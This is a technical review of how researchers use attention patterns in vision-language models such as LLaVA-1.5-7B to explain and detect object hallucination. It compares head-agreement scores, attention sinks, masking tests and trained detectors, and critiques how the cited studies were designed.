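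To get one number per layer, Li and colleagues add up the overlaps of all pairs among the *K* selected heads:

$$\mathrm{CHSS}^{\ell}=\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{s<k}\mathrm{SoftIoU}(A_s^{\ell},A_k^{\ell})$$

The cross-head stability score (CHSS) adds up the overlap for each pair of heads once, then divides by *K*(*K* − 1), which is twice the number of pairs. The score is therefore half the average overlap and cannot exceed 0.5. For the three maps above, the overlaps are 0.82, 0.25 and 0.33, so the average is 0.47 and the score is 0.23. The halving doesn't change which layer has the most agreement, but it reduces the weight of head agreement when Li and colleagues add this score to two others.

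SoftIoU compares individual patches, which makes it a poor match for what Jiang and colleagues described. If two heads focus on different parts of the same bus, such as a wheel and the windscreen, their overlap is 0 even though they attend to the same object. Two heads that spread their attention evenly over the image have an overlap of 1, although neither singles out an object. SoftIoU also doesn't rescale the maps, so heads with identical attention patterns can have a low overlap. For example, if one head's attention to three regions is (0.21, 0.06, 0.03) and another's is (0.07, 0.02, 0.01), the overlap is only 0.33.

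Head selection adds to this problem. Li and colleagues score each head in a layer by adding the largest weight in its attention map to the map's entropy, then keep the heads with the highest scores. They say the score measures how strong and concentrated the attention is, and expect high-scoring heads to be more reliable. But entropy is highest when attention is least concentrated, and the same paper associates diffuse, high-entropy maps with hallucination. If the weights in each map sum to 1, a head that puts all its attention on one of 576 patches scores 1, and a head that spreads it evenly scores about 6.36.

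The tension remains even if the maps are not rescaled. Entropy then also rises with the amount of image attention, so the ranking partly favours heads that attend to the image a lot, which would be sensible. But if two heads each give the image 10% of their attention, the one that spreads it evenly still scores 0.87, and the one that focuses it on a single patch scores 0.33. Unless the code differs from the published formula, the method tends to select diffuse heads, and diffuse maps overlap more easily than focused ones.

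The paper's evidence on head agreement comes mainly from two examples. In the first, the heads of one layer attended to similar, concentrated regions for a real "bus" and to diffuse, inconsistent ones for a hallucinated "people". Jiang and colleagues also used a real "bus" and a hallucinated "people", so the two papers' examples may not be independent. In the second, agreement was relatively high in layers 27 and 28, where the logit lens gave better predictions, and lowest in the last layer, where the model produced a hallucinated word. This example compares layers for only one word and includes no grounded word as a control. Agreement may be low in the last layer for correct words too, since LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention normally moves away from the image by then.

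Li and colleagues use these scores in a decoding method. The method worked less well in LLaVA-1.5 without the cross-head score. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing that score made little difference to the share of captions containing a hallucination and slightly lowered the share of hallucinated objects. This is at most indirect evidence that head disagreement accompanies errors.

### Changes of focus between words

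A head's attention map can also change from one word to the next. *SAKED* measures this change as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the head's maps for the current and previous words, then averages it over the heads. This divergence is the average of two KL divergences, from each map to the midpoint between them. Unlike KL divergence, it doesn't depend on the order of the maps, and it cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. It is about 0.007 when a map changes from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and about 0.23 for the larger shift to (0.1, 0.3, 0.6).

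The idea is that neighbouring words often describe the same thing, as in "yellow bus", so attention should stay in the same place. In the paper's example, the divergence was low in every layer for "bus" and much higher for the hallucinated "people", especially in deeper layers.

The comparison is unfair because "bus" follows an adjective that describes it. When a caption moves on to a new object, attention should move too, whether or not the object is real. A better control for "people" would be a real object that the caption had just introduced.

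### Heads that depart from the majority

Heads within a layer may disagree because most attend to the right region and a few do not. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) illustrate this split in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Region-Aware Attention Recalibration*, where "reliable" heads focus on the main object and a "hallucination head" attends to irrelevant parts of the background. They write that they observed this by measuring each head's KL divergence from a layer-wide consensus, but they report neither the values nor the number of tokens they used.

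The consensus score for each patch is the median of its pre-softmax attention scores across heads. The median resists outliers. If four heads give a patch a score of 1 and a fifth gives it 9, the mean is 2.6 but the median is still 1. The standard deviation across heads then shows where in the image the heads disagree.

Both calculations ignore whether a score is positive or negative, so a head that gives a patch a score of 4 and a head that gives it −4 count as agreeing completely. After the softmax, a patch with a score of 4 gets about 3,000 times the weight of a patch with a score of −4 in the same head, so the two heads may treat the patch in opposite ways.

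The majority may also be wrong. Most heads may attend to a large bus and only a few to a small dog behind it, but those few are the ones that matter when the model names the dog. Xu and colleagues, whose method adjusts attention towards the consensus, acknowledge this risk and propose that future versions preserve minority heads that correctly capture secondary details.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, ranked attention heads in LLaVA-1.5 by how much they attended to the image when the model answered POPE questions. They called the top *k* heads "visual" and the bottom *k* "non-visual", for *k* of 2, 4 and 8, and measured each head's activity as the length (L2 norm) of its output vector. When the model answered incorrectly, the visual heads were less active and the non-visual heads more active than when it answered correctly. The direction was the same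 for all three values of *k*, but they don't state how many answers they compared.

This design leaves out the heads in between, which are the great majority. It also counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, although a wrong "no" denies an object that is in the image.

*Role-Break in Attention Heads* reports that a classifier given only the length of every head's output vector in LLaVA-1.5-7B had an AUROC of 76% on COCO captions but only 54% on POPE, barely better than guessing. The two papers chose and labelled answers differently, so this doesn't refute the earlier finding, but the length of a head's output is evidently not a dependable sign of error.

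*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) reports a similar division. It compares twenty heads that are sensitive to hallucination, twenty that are insensitive and twenty average ones. All three groups gave more attention on average to text tokens than to image tokens, and the gap was widest in the sensitive heads. The sensitive heads' attention maps in LLaVA-7B were similar to their maps in Vicuna-7B, the language model on which LLaVA-7B is based (cosine similarity 0.81). The paper suggests that these heads inherited their bias toward text from the language model. That bias would be present for every word, so it would not by itself explain why the model errs on one object and not another.

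### Departures from a head's own baseline

A head that gives the image little attention may simply be doing its usual job. To tell whether it is behaving unusually, one has to compare it with its own behaviour on other words rather than with other heads in the layer. Wang and colleagues made this comparison in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, which has the most thorough statistics on individual heads.

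They divide the tokens that a head can attend to into four sources: the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own output. The head's attention to each source is a share, and the four shares sum to 1. For each head, they average the shares over grounded tokens and call the result the head's "faithful role". They also record the standard deviation of each share, which shows how much it normally varies. A Role-Break is a departure from this baseline. For source *s*, head *h* in layer *ℓ* and token *y<sub>k</sub>*, they standardise it as

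$$r_{\ell,h,s}(y_k)=\frac{\pi_{\ell,h,s}(y_k)-\mu_{\ell,h,s}}{\sigma_{\ell,h,s}}$$

where *π* is the share for this token, *μ* the head's average and *σ* its standard deviation. The published formula again adds a tiny constant to the denominator. The table works through an invented head.

| Source | Usual share | Standard deviation | Share for this token | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | −1.0 |
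| Image | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 | −2.5 |
| User's text | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.0 |
| Model's own output | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.35 | +3.0 |

Here the head's attention has shifted from the image towards the text the model has already generated. Standardising matters because the same fall of 0.10 in image attention would be unremarkable in a head whose share often varies that much. With 1,024 heads and four sources, LLaVA-1.5-7B has 4,096 of these deviations for each token.

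Wang and colleagues studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on two tasks. In the first, the models captioned 500 COCO images. In the second, the researchers gave the models 9,000 POPE questions about the same images, supplying the answer to each question once as "Yes" and once as "No", and labelled the wrong answer as hallucinated.

In the POPE results, the two versions of a question are identical up to the answer, so the model's attention is also identical up to that point. Any difference in attention must arise once the answer is in place, so it cannot have caused the answer. In many cases, the model would never have given that answer. The paper also defines attention in captions from the generated token itself, so the caption results may also reflect what happens after the model has chosen the word.

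### Are the baselines and departures stable?

To check that the baseline did not depend on which tokens went into it, Wang and colleagues split the grounded tokens randomly into two halves, calculated every head's average shares in each half and correlated the two sets. The correlation was at least 0.9999 in all four combinations. The differences between heads were 98 to 853 times as large as the error in estimating each head's average.

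These figures show that heads differ greatly from one another and that a few hundred images are enough to estimate their averages. A head may still divide its attention differently from one grounded token to the next. The standard deviation measures that variation, and it was also nearly identical in the two halves, with a correlation of at least 0.9987.

To test the departures, they had to control for word position, because hallucinated objects tend to come later in a caption, when the model's own output is longer and can attract more attention. They paired each hallucinated token with the nearest available grounded token in the same caption, using each grounded token at most once. For each head and source, they divided the average difference within pairs by its standard error, so that a small but consistent difference could count as much as a large but erratic one.

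They then split the captions into halves and compared the patterns using cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity ranged from 0.757 to 0.996 across the four combinations, so hallucinated tokens shift the heads in a similar way in new captions.

The departures were also concentrated in certain heads. Wang and colleagues used one half of the data to select the tenth of heads with the strongest effects. In the other half, those heads accounted for 21% to 33% of the "energy", the sum of the squared effects. When they simulated the absence of a real effect by randomly reversing the signs of the differences, caption by caption, the top tenth's share was only 10% to 12%.

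In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this tenth is about 102 heads. They hold two to three times their proportional share of the energy, but the other nine-tenths still hold 67% to 79% of it. The change therefore extends across much of the model, though it is stronger in some heads than in others. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few heads are faulty and most are reliable.

The nearest grounded token may be several sentences away, so pairing cannot entirely remove the effect of position. As a further check, the researchers estimated how shares normally change with position in grounded text and subtracted that trend. Both the cosine similarity and the energy share changed by only about 0.03.

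In LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, the overall size of the heads' deviation from their baselines barely distinguished hallucinated tokens from others, with an AUROC of 55.5%, while the full pattern of deviations across heads reached 91.3%. Shuffling the heads, which removed the information about which deviation belonged to which head, reduced this to 79.6%. Removing the plus and minus signs reduced it only to 89.3%. During hallucination, certain heads seem to move further from their baselines than usual while others stay closer, leaving the total about the same.

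### Why no single feature keeps its direction

Explanations of hallucination often name one direction of change, such as too little attention to the image or too much to the model's own text. For each head, Wang and colleagues tested whether higher values of six features went with hallucinated or grounded tokens: the four shares, the ratio of text to image attention, and how evenly the head spreads its attention over the image.

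For most features, the direction of the effect differed between heads even within one model and task. The overall direction for image attention also reversed between captions and POPE, and the layers where it had the strongest effect differed between LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. No feature had the same direction across heads, models, tasks and layers.

There are several likely reasons. Heads do different jobs, so one that collects visual detail may respond to an error differently from one that tracks the sentence so far. Because each head divides its attention into four shares, a head that gives less to the user's text must also give more to something else, possibly the image. The tasks differ as well. In a caption, a hallucinated token names an absent object. On POPE, half of the questions concern objects that are present, and for these the answer labelled as hallucinated is "No". The model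 can then attend to the object, which could help reverse the direction for image attention.

When attention heads in the same layer change in opposite directions, the changes cancel out in the layer's average, as they do for LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention to the first input token. Averaging the heads in each layer made Wang and colleagues' classifiers less accurate in all four combinations, most of all on captions.

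This is consistent with the lower average image attention that Jiang and colleagues found for hallucinated tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, because the average can fall even when image attention rises in many individual heads. But it limits what the average can explain and affects how researchers should look for important heads. For example, *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) shortlists heads for its interventions by how much their image attention drops around hallucinated words, so it misses heads whose image attention rises.

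### Three patterns of departure

The direction also differs between hallucinations. Wang and colleagues took all the hallucinated tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of about 2,000 COCO images and compared each one's shares with those of grounded tokens at a similar position. They then grouped the tokens with K-means, an algorithm that divides data into a chosen number of clusters around central points. A standard measure of how well clusters separate, the silhouette score, favoured three:

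- In the image-heavy cluster, attention to the image is higher than for comparable grounded tokens.
- In the self-heavy cluster, attention to the model's own output is higher.
- In the image-suppressed cluster, attention to the image is lower.

The image-suppressed cluster fits the view that models hallucinate when they attend too little to the image, and the self-heavy cluster fits the view that they hallucinate when they rely on a language prior. Neither view explains the image-heavy cluster, where the model attends to the image more than usual and still names an absent object. A detector based only on low image attention would tend to miss these tokens, and they may be one reason why the distributions Jiang and colleagues measured overlap so much.

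The clusters may not be three distinct kinds of error. K-means always returns the number of clusters it is set to find, and the silhouette score can compare three clusters with two or four but not with one. The tokens could lie along a continuous range, with the clusters marking its ends. Even so, a range that runs from more image attention than normal to less is evidence against attributing every hallucination to the same drift of attention. The analysis covers only one model and one task. Wang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether Role-Break causes hallucination, results from it or is a partial attempt at self-correction.

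Role-Break, like image attention, doesn't measure where in the image a head attends. A head could move all its image attention from the bus to the pavement and show no Role-Break. Every head in a layer could also give the image a larger share of its attention than usual while all of them attend to the same patch. An image-heavy hallucination could therefore involve heads that scatter their attention over several objects, as Jiang and colleagues described for "people", or heads that all attend to one object, which the model misidentifies.

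## What the attended regions contain

An attention map shows which image regions a model attends to when it names an object, but not how much those regions contributed to the word or what information their image tokens hold.

Researchers debated a similar problem in text classifiers before they turned to vision-language models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of how much each word mattered. They also found very different weights could produce equivalent predictions, which makes it hard to treat any one set of weights as the explanation.

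In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that this test was too easy. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. A film review in their data has 179 tokens on average and the prediction is a single number, so many sets of weights will give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to copy the original predictions with different attention. They succeeded, but the new weights were less useful for guiding a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. Its F1 score on film reviews was 90.5% with the original weights and 70.0% with the new ones. The original weights therefore carried information about which words mattered, even though other weights could have led to the same prediction.

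These were small recurrent networks with one attention layer. LLaVA-1.5-7B cannot do without attention, because it is the only route from the image tokens to the generated text. But the attention weights can be a poor guide to which image information the model used.

### Weight and influence

A head's output depends on the vectors it adds up as well as on their weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output for token *i* as

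$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,f(x_j)$$

where *α<sub>i,j</sub>* is the weight on token *j* and *f*(*x<sub>j</sub>*) is that token's vector after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it. They measure a token's contribution by the length of the product, ‖*αf*(*x*)‖. Suppose a head gives a patch of wall a weight of 0.6 and a patch of dog a weight of 0.1. If their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.2 and 3, the contributions are 0.12 and 0.30. The dog contributes two and a half times as much as the wall, although the wall has six times the weight on the heat map.

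Kobayashi and colleagues found an example of this in BERT, a text-only language model. BERT gives very large weights to a marker that separates passages, but the marker's transformed vectors tend to be short where its weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributes little. For ordinary words, weight and length were almost unrelated (−0.06). One explanation is that a head's weights must sum to 1, so when nothing is relevant, the weight has to go where it has little effect.

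A vector's length doesn't fully measure its influence either, because a long vector may point in a direction unrelated to the object's name, or a later layer may cancel it.

### Attention sinks in the image

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, noticed that a few image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, like BERT's marker, get high attention weights regardless of the word. For example, the same irrelevant patches stand out on the maps for "knife" and "cup". The vectors of these tokens have extreme values in two fixed positions, the same two as in the text's own sink, the first token of the input. Kang and colleagues count an image token as a visual attention sink if either value is at least 20 times the vector's root mean square. The extreme values emerge in layer 2, and the sinks persist to the last layer.

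To test whether the model uses these sink tokens, Kang and colleagues blocked the text tokens from attending to them. Performance hardly changed, whereas blocking the same number of random image tokens reduced it considerably. The sinks also contributed much less than other image tokens by Kobayashi and colleagues' measure.

Location alone is not enough to identify a visual sink. In COCO images, 93.7% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual sinks lie in the background, but so do 90.5% of all its image tokens.

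Sinks complicate the usual measures of attention:

- **Image attention** includes the weight on sinks. A head that gives the image 0.30 of its attention may give only 0.06 to informative patches. Kang and colleagues therefore calculate the share of a head's image attention that falls outside the sinks, which is 0.2 in this example. Heads with a high share tended to focus on relevant regions. Blocking image information in those heads hurt LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE performance more than blocking it in random heads.
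- **Layer-to-layer drift** looks smaller when sinks are present. If a sink holds half the image attention in two adjacent layers, the KL divergence is half what it would be for the other patches alone.
- **Head disagreement** looks smaller too, because two heads that share a sink overlap there even if the rest of their attention is on different objects.

However, some sinks carry useful information. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) traced some of LLaVA-1.5-7B's sinks to its vision encoder, where three to five tokens per image typically have unusually long vectors. The language model gives these tokens about seven times as much attention as the rest. Their extreme values are in different positions from those Kang and colleagues used, so the two papers may largely describe different tokens.

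Luo and colleagues blocked attention to image tokens inside the language model, so that the tokens could not exchange information there, and then decoded them into words. In 300 images of cats, the encoder's sinks were strongly associated with "cat", while other tokens produced far fewer related words. The sinks seem to summarise the scene. The model answered questions about the whole image well when the sinks were its only visual input, and it answered questions about local details better when they were removed.

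When an attention map highlights an empty patch of wall, the token there may therefore hold almost no information, or it may hold a summary that includes the cat on the other side of the room. In the second case, the model can be attending to relevant information even though the highlighted region looks irrelevant.

### Testing a map by hiding parts of the image

To test whether an attention map marks what the model used, researchers can hide the attended regions and check whether the output changes. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) hid the 30% of patches with the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 11.3 points in PaliGemma-3B.

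Although the models needed information from the attended patches, the shape of the attention map was almost useless for predicting whether an answer was correct. Mann and colleagues pooled 3,090 examples across these two models and Qwen2-VL-7B. Correctness had a correlation of −0.012 with the map's entropy, which measures how spread out the attention is, and 0.001 with the number of separate areas of high attention. These maps average over the heads and over the words of the answer, so the result doesn't rule out informative patterns in individual heads.

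Hiding 30% of an image could reduce accuracy no matter which patches are hidden, so a random control is important. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) includes one for a model with a visual grounder, a component whose attention picks out regions of the image. On V\* Bench, a visual search test, hiding the grounder's top regions cut accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while hiding the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%. This is strong evidence that the grounder's attention marks regions the model relies on, but attention in ordinary heads may be a less reliable guide.

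Results for other models and tasks are mixed. In *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026) combined attention from all heads and layers while models read charts, and report that the maps passed a deletion test. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) audited the heat maps of medical vision-language models with three tests. It compared the maps' overlap with the marked finding to their overlap with control boxes, compared the maps with radiologists' outlines, and hid patches to see which ones affected the output. Every vision-language model failed at least one test. Classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three, so the tests were not impossibly strict.

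Even when a model attends to the right region, it may use the contents incorrectly. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used questions for which people had marked the relevant part of the image. In the deeper layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and models from several other families, the marked part got more attention than the rest of the image even when the answer was wrong. They attribute one such error to the training text, in which the words "logitech" and "nano receiver" probably often appear together.

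Liu and colleagues studied questions whose answers were visible in the image. But a hallucinated object isn't in the image, so there is no correct region for the model to attend to, and researchers have to examine what the attended region contains instead.

### Reading the attended regions as words

Wang and colleagues found in *Same Attention, Different Truths* that grounded and hallucinated objects get similar amounts of attention in layers 20 to 27 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They then used the logit lens to decode the image tokens with the most attention in those layers.

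In one photograph, a child sits on a suitcase. LLaVA-1.5-7B's caption correctly mentions the suitcase but adds a cell phone that is not there. For "suitcase", the most attended patches cover the suitcase and decode to fragments such as "suit" and "lug", the beginning of "luggage". For "cell phone", the model attends to a blurry area of ground, which does not decode to anything like a phone.

These readings are more informative because LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens come before the caption. The caption can affect which patches the model attends to, but not what those patches decode to, so the caption's earlier words cannot be the reason a patch decodes to "suit".

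Wang and colleagues turned the comparison into a detector, the Logit-Lens Consistency Check. It has three steps:

1. Select nouns for which image attention in layers 20 to 27 averages more than 0.15.
2. Find the three image tokens with the most attention and decode each into its most probable word.
3. Flag the noun as hallucinated if none of the three words is close enough to it in meaning. "Vehicle" would count as a match for "car", for example.

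They tested the check on LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 500 COCO images and compared it with SVAR and InterConf. SVAR measures only how much attention goes to the image. InterConf uses logit-lens probabilities from all layers to judge whether the object is in the image, without first locating the attended region.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | 78.7% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
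| SVAR | 65.0% | 72.2% | 68.4% |
| InterConf | 67.2% | 69.1% | 68.1% |

The published precision and recall for the consistency check imply an F1 score of 79.1%, trivially different from the reported 79.3%. The choice of three image tokens is a larger concern. Wang and colleagues tried one to five, and their result for three is identical to the main result, so they seem to have chosen the setting on the same data they used to report performance. This probably inflates the score somewhat. But F1 was at least 69.6% with every other setting, still higher than for SVAR and InterConf.

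The advantage over InterConf suggests that attention helps locate the relevant evidence, although the two methods also differ in which layers they use and how they compare words.

The link between hallucination and mismatched readings is strong but not universal, since the check missed about a fifth of hallucinated objects. In some of these cases, one of the attended patches presumably decoded to the absent object, which would suggest a mistake in the image tokens. In others, the noun may have had too little image attention to pass the first step.

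The check also works less well on other models. F1 was 76.3% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, 71.9% for Shikra-7B and 70.0% for Qwen2-VL-7B.

### Masking the attended regions

A mismatched reading doesn't explain why the model named the object. To investigate this, Wang and colleagues averaged the attention maps for each hallucinated object over layers 20 to 27 and masked the most attended patches with a plain colour. They then had the model describe the image again and checked whether the new caption still mentioned the object.

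When the object disappeared, they classified the error as a **visual uncertainty** hallucination. The masked regions were typically blurry or ambiguous, such as a round, ceramic-like area that the model called a bowl. In another example, the model hallucinated a handbag while attending to folds of clothing and small shadows, which decoded to "bottle".

When the model still mentioned the object after masking, they classified the error as a **contextual prior** hallucination. For instance, a model describing a kitchen still mentioned a microwave after the mask covered the region it had attended to, and its attention moved elsewhere. In these cases, the attended regions often decoded to things that were in the image. The region for the microwave decoded to "vent", and the region for a hallucinated chair to "lamp".

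Across the 500 images, visual uncertainty hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5-7B outnumbered contextual prior ones by about two to one.

The contextual prior cases are evidence against a simple causal account of drift. When the vent was hidden, the model's attention changed but it still produced the word "microwave", which suggests that attention to the vent was not the cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to attend to some part of the image before it names any object, even when the kitchen has already made "microwave" likely. The shift in attention would then accompany the error without causing it.

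This shift is between two runs of the model, one on the original image and one on the masked image. It differs from layer-to-layer drift and head disagreement. Wang and colleagues measured neither of these in the two groups, although the same explanation could apply to both.

The visual uncertainty cases may not involve misdirected attention either. When "bowl" is a candidate word, the model should attend to the round, ceramic-like area. The mistake may be in how the model interprets that area, and moving its attention elsewhere might remove the hallucination only by hiding the ambiguous evidence.

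### How far the masking test supports the two types

The main weakness is that Wang and colleagues report no comparison with masking random patches. Each word in a caption depends on the words before it, so a small change to the image can alter much of the text that follows. An object may then disappear because the new caption doesn't include the sentence that mentioned it.

The paper's examples show such changes. LLaVA-1.5-7B described a woman and a girl under an umbrella, a parked car, and a hallucinated handbag. After masking, the caption no longer mentioned the handbag, but it described two cars instead of one. In a caption about a couch and a television on a lawn, masking removed a hallucinated bicycle, but the new caption also left out a parked car and was much shorter. If random masks removed hallucinated objects nearly as often as masks over the attended region, many of the errors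 classified as visual uncertainty would have little to do with that region.

Besides blocking attention, masking the image changes the input to the vision encoder, so the tokens for neighbouring patches also change. The plain-coloured patch may itself look like an object. Kang and colleagues' method of blocking attention to selected tokens avoids these problems because it leaves the image unchanged. A cleaner test would keep the caption fixed up to the word "handbag", block attention to the chosen tokens, and compare the fall in the word's probability with the fall after blocking random tokens.

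The opposite error is also possible. A hallucination that persists after masking may still have a visual cause, because the model may find similar evidence elsewhere in the image. In a kitchen, for example, many surfaces and appliances could suggest a microwave, and masking one leaves the others visible. Masking more patches might therefore move some cases from the contextual-prior category to the visual-uncertainty category, so the two-to-one ratio depends partly on how much of the image is masked.

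Attention sinks could have a similar effect. If the most attended token is an uninformative sink, hiding its patch may do nothing, and the hallucination would wrongly count as a contextual prior case. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that sinks may add noise to their method. The consistency check suggests this noise is limited in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In their captions, 20.4% of mentioned objects were hallucinated. At that rate, the check's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged only about 6% of real objects, so for most real objects, at least one of the three most attended tokens decoded to the right word.

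The logit-lens check keeps only the most probable word for each image token, so a patch that decodes to "floor" may also contain weaker evidence for a phone. In Qwen2-VL-7B, Wang and colleagues got meaningful words only from the last one or two layers, and earlier layers often produced unrelated or malformed tokens. The model names most objects correctly, so its earlier layers must carry visual information that the logit lens can't decode.

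## Detectors built on attention patterns

A detector has to judge whether each object a model names is in the image. Attention-based detectors differ mainly in how much of the attention pattern they keep. SVAR condenses the weights from 14 layers into one number, whereas *DHCP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) feeds every weight on every image token to a small neural network.

| Detector | Inputs for LLaVA-1.5-7B | What the inputs measure |
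|---|---|---|
| SVAR | 1 | Image attention in layers 5–18 |
| Wen and colleagues | 34 | Drift between adjacent layers, plus three probability values |
| Jiang and colleagues' network | 448 | Image attention of each head in layers 5–18 |
| Role-Break | 3,072 | Each head's division of attention between four sources |
| DHCP | 589,824 | Each head's attention to each image token |

SVAR needs only a threshold. The other four need training examples that someone has labelled as grounded or hallucinated.

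### One score per word

SVAR was first reported to have an AUROC of about 74% on LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, which means it misranked roughly one in four pairs of a hallucinated and a real object token. Jiang and colleagues found that this was 8.8 percentage points higher than InterConf's AUROC, which is based on logit-lens probabilities.

Results from later tests of SVAR vary. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) reports 74.9% for the same model on 1,000 COCO images, while Wen and colleagues got 80.9%. SVAR involves no training, so the gap probably comes from the prompts, caption length or choice of images.

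Other single scores use different parts of the attention pattern. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* proposes a score that reached 76.6%, only slightly better than SVAR on the same images. In *PAS*, Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025) measure attention to the words the model has already written rather than to the image. They argue that in many hallucinations the model effectively ignores the image and infers the object from its own text. This score is especially susceptible to the effect of word position.

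### One drift value per layer

Wen and colleagues keep a value for each layer instead of a single total. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the drift profile consists of the 31 KL divergences between adjacent layers. They combine it with a test of whether the word depends on the part of the image that the model attended to:

1. Find the pair of adjacent layers with the largest drift, and take the attention map from the earlier layer.
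2. Enlarge the map to the size of the image, and paint the 30% of pixels with the most attention grey.
3. Run the model again with the same prompt and the same preceding words, and record the new probability of the same object token.

If masking lowers the probability of "bus" from 0.80 to 0.30, the word probably depended on the masked region. If the probability of "bench" falls only from 0.40 to 0.38, that word may have come from the language prior. The detector receives the probabilities before and after masking, their difference, and the drift profile. A network with two hidden layers converts these 34 values into a hallucination score.

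Wen and colleagues trained and tested the detector on captions of 5,000 COCO images, keeping all objects from each image in the same data split. The table gives the AUROC for each set of inputs.

| Model | Drift only | Probabilities only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.7% | 72.8% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.3% | 66.1% | 82.6% |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | 86.3% | 57.8% | 87.1% |

Drift accounts for most of the detector's performance, and the probabilities add between 0.8 and 2.3 points. Even this gain may have little to do with masking, because one of the three inputs is the word's original probability. In the same paper, that probability alone scored 71.5%, 63.6% and 61.8% on the three models. Compared with these scores, the results with the masked run added were slightly better for two models and worse for InternVL-2.5-4B. Mask size also made little difference on LLaVA-1.5-7B,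 where AUROC stayed between 87.2% and 88.0% whether the mask covered 10% or 50% of the image.

The most revealing ablation replaces the drift profile with simpler summaries, again on LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions.

| Drift information | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Largest value | 72.7% |
| Largest value and its two neighbours | 76.5% |
| Mean | 78.2% |
| Largest value and its four neighbours | 79.1% |
| Mean, maximum and standard deviation | 80.6% |
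| Full sequence | 88.0% |

The full-sequence score matches the complete detector's score in the paper's other ablations, so it appears to include the probabilities. If the other rows also include them, the largest drift value adds nothing, since the probabilities reach 72.8% without it. If the other rows leave them out, those rows should be compared with the 85.7% for drift alone. Either way, a learned profile works far better than the rule that a large drift means hallucination.

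This makes the detector's success harder to interpret, because the network could respond to any combination of layers, such as high drift into layer 12 together with low drift into layer 25. Wen and colleagues do not show that their networks rely on the extra middle-layer drift they observed for hallucinated objects.

The advantage also depends on the task. The next table compares the complete detector with the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, a simple measure of uncertainty that needs neither training nor attention weights. Each cell gives the detector's AUROC first, then entropy's.

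| Model | COCO captions | POPE | Pascal VOC questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 87.4% / 72.6% | 81.4% / 81.1% | 94.9% / 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.6% / 65.4% | 82.5% / 80.8% | 92.1% / 90.9% |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | 87.1% / 62.4% | 81.1% / 83.2% | 92.8% / 89.9% |

The detector far outperforms entropy on captions, but on POPE, entropy nearly matches it for LLaVA-1.5-7B and beats it for InternVL-2.5-4B. This is probably because a yes/no question has only two plausible answers, so uncertainty about the next word reflects uncertainty about the object. In a caption, entropy may be high only because "bus" and "vehicle" are both correct. The detector's inputs also include the probability of the answer, which carries much of the same information as entropy on a yes/no question. Without a drift-only result for POPE, it is unclear whether drift contributes anything there.

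### Values for individual heads

Averaging the heads discards information that earlier analyses found useful. Jiang and colleagues kept this information by training a small network on the image attention of each head separately. They used the same LLaVA-1.5-7B captions as for SVAR, training on 80% of them and testing on the rest.

| Layers | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89.6% | 82.6% |
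| 5–18 | 90.2% | 84.5% |
| 19–26 | 87.3% | 81.5% |
| 27–31 | 84.3% | 77.7% |
| All | 90.3% | 84.5% |

Layers 5 to 18 score highest of the four ranges, which Jiang and colleagues take as support for their account of the middle layers. But layers 0 to 4 score only 0.6 points lower, with about a third as many inputs. That gap is smaller than the sampling error of each score, which is roughly one point on a test set of about 1,250 tokens. If the middle layers were special because the model gathers visual information there, the first five layers should do clearly worse.

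Jiang and colleagues reply that the pattern in layers 5 to 18 is explicit because a simple sum reveals it, while reading the signal in the other layers requires a trained network. This shows that the signal is easier to read in the middle layers, but it doesn't show that the signal originates there.

In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang and colleagues found no systematic difference in average image attention in layers 19 to 26, and they criticise SVAR for relying on earlier layers. Yet Jiang and colleagues' network reached 87.3% from individual heads in layers 19 to 26, and did better still with layers 5 to 18. The average could stay the same because attention rises in some heads and falls in others.

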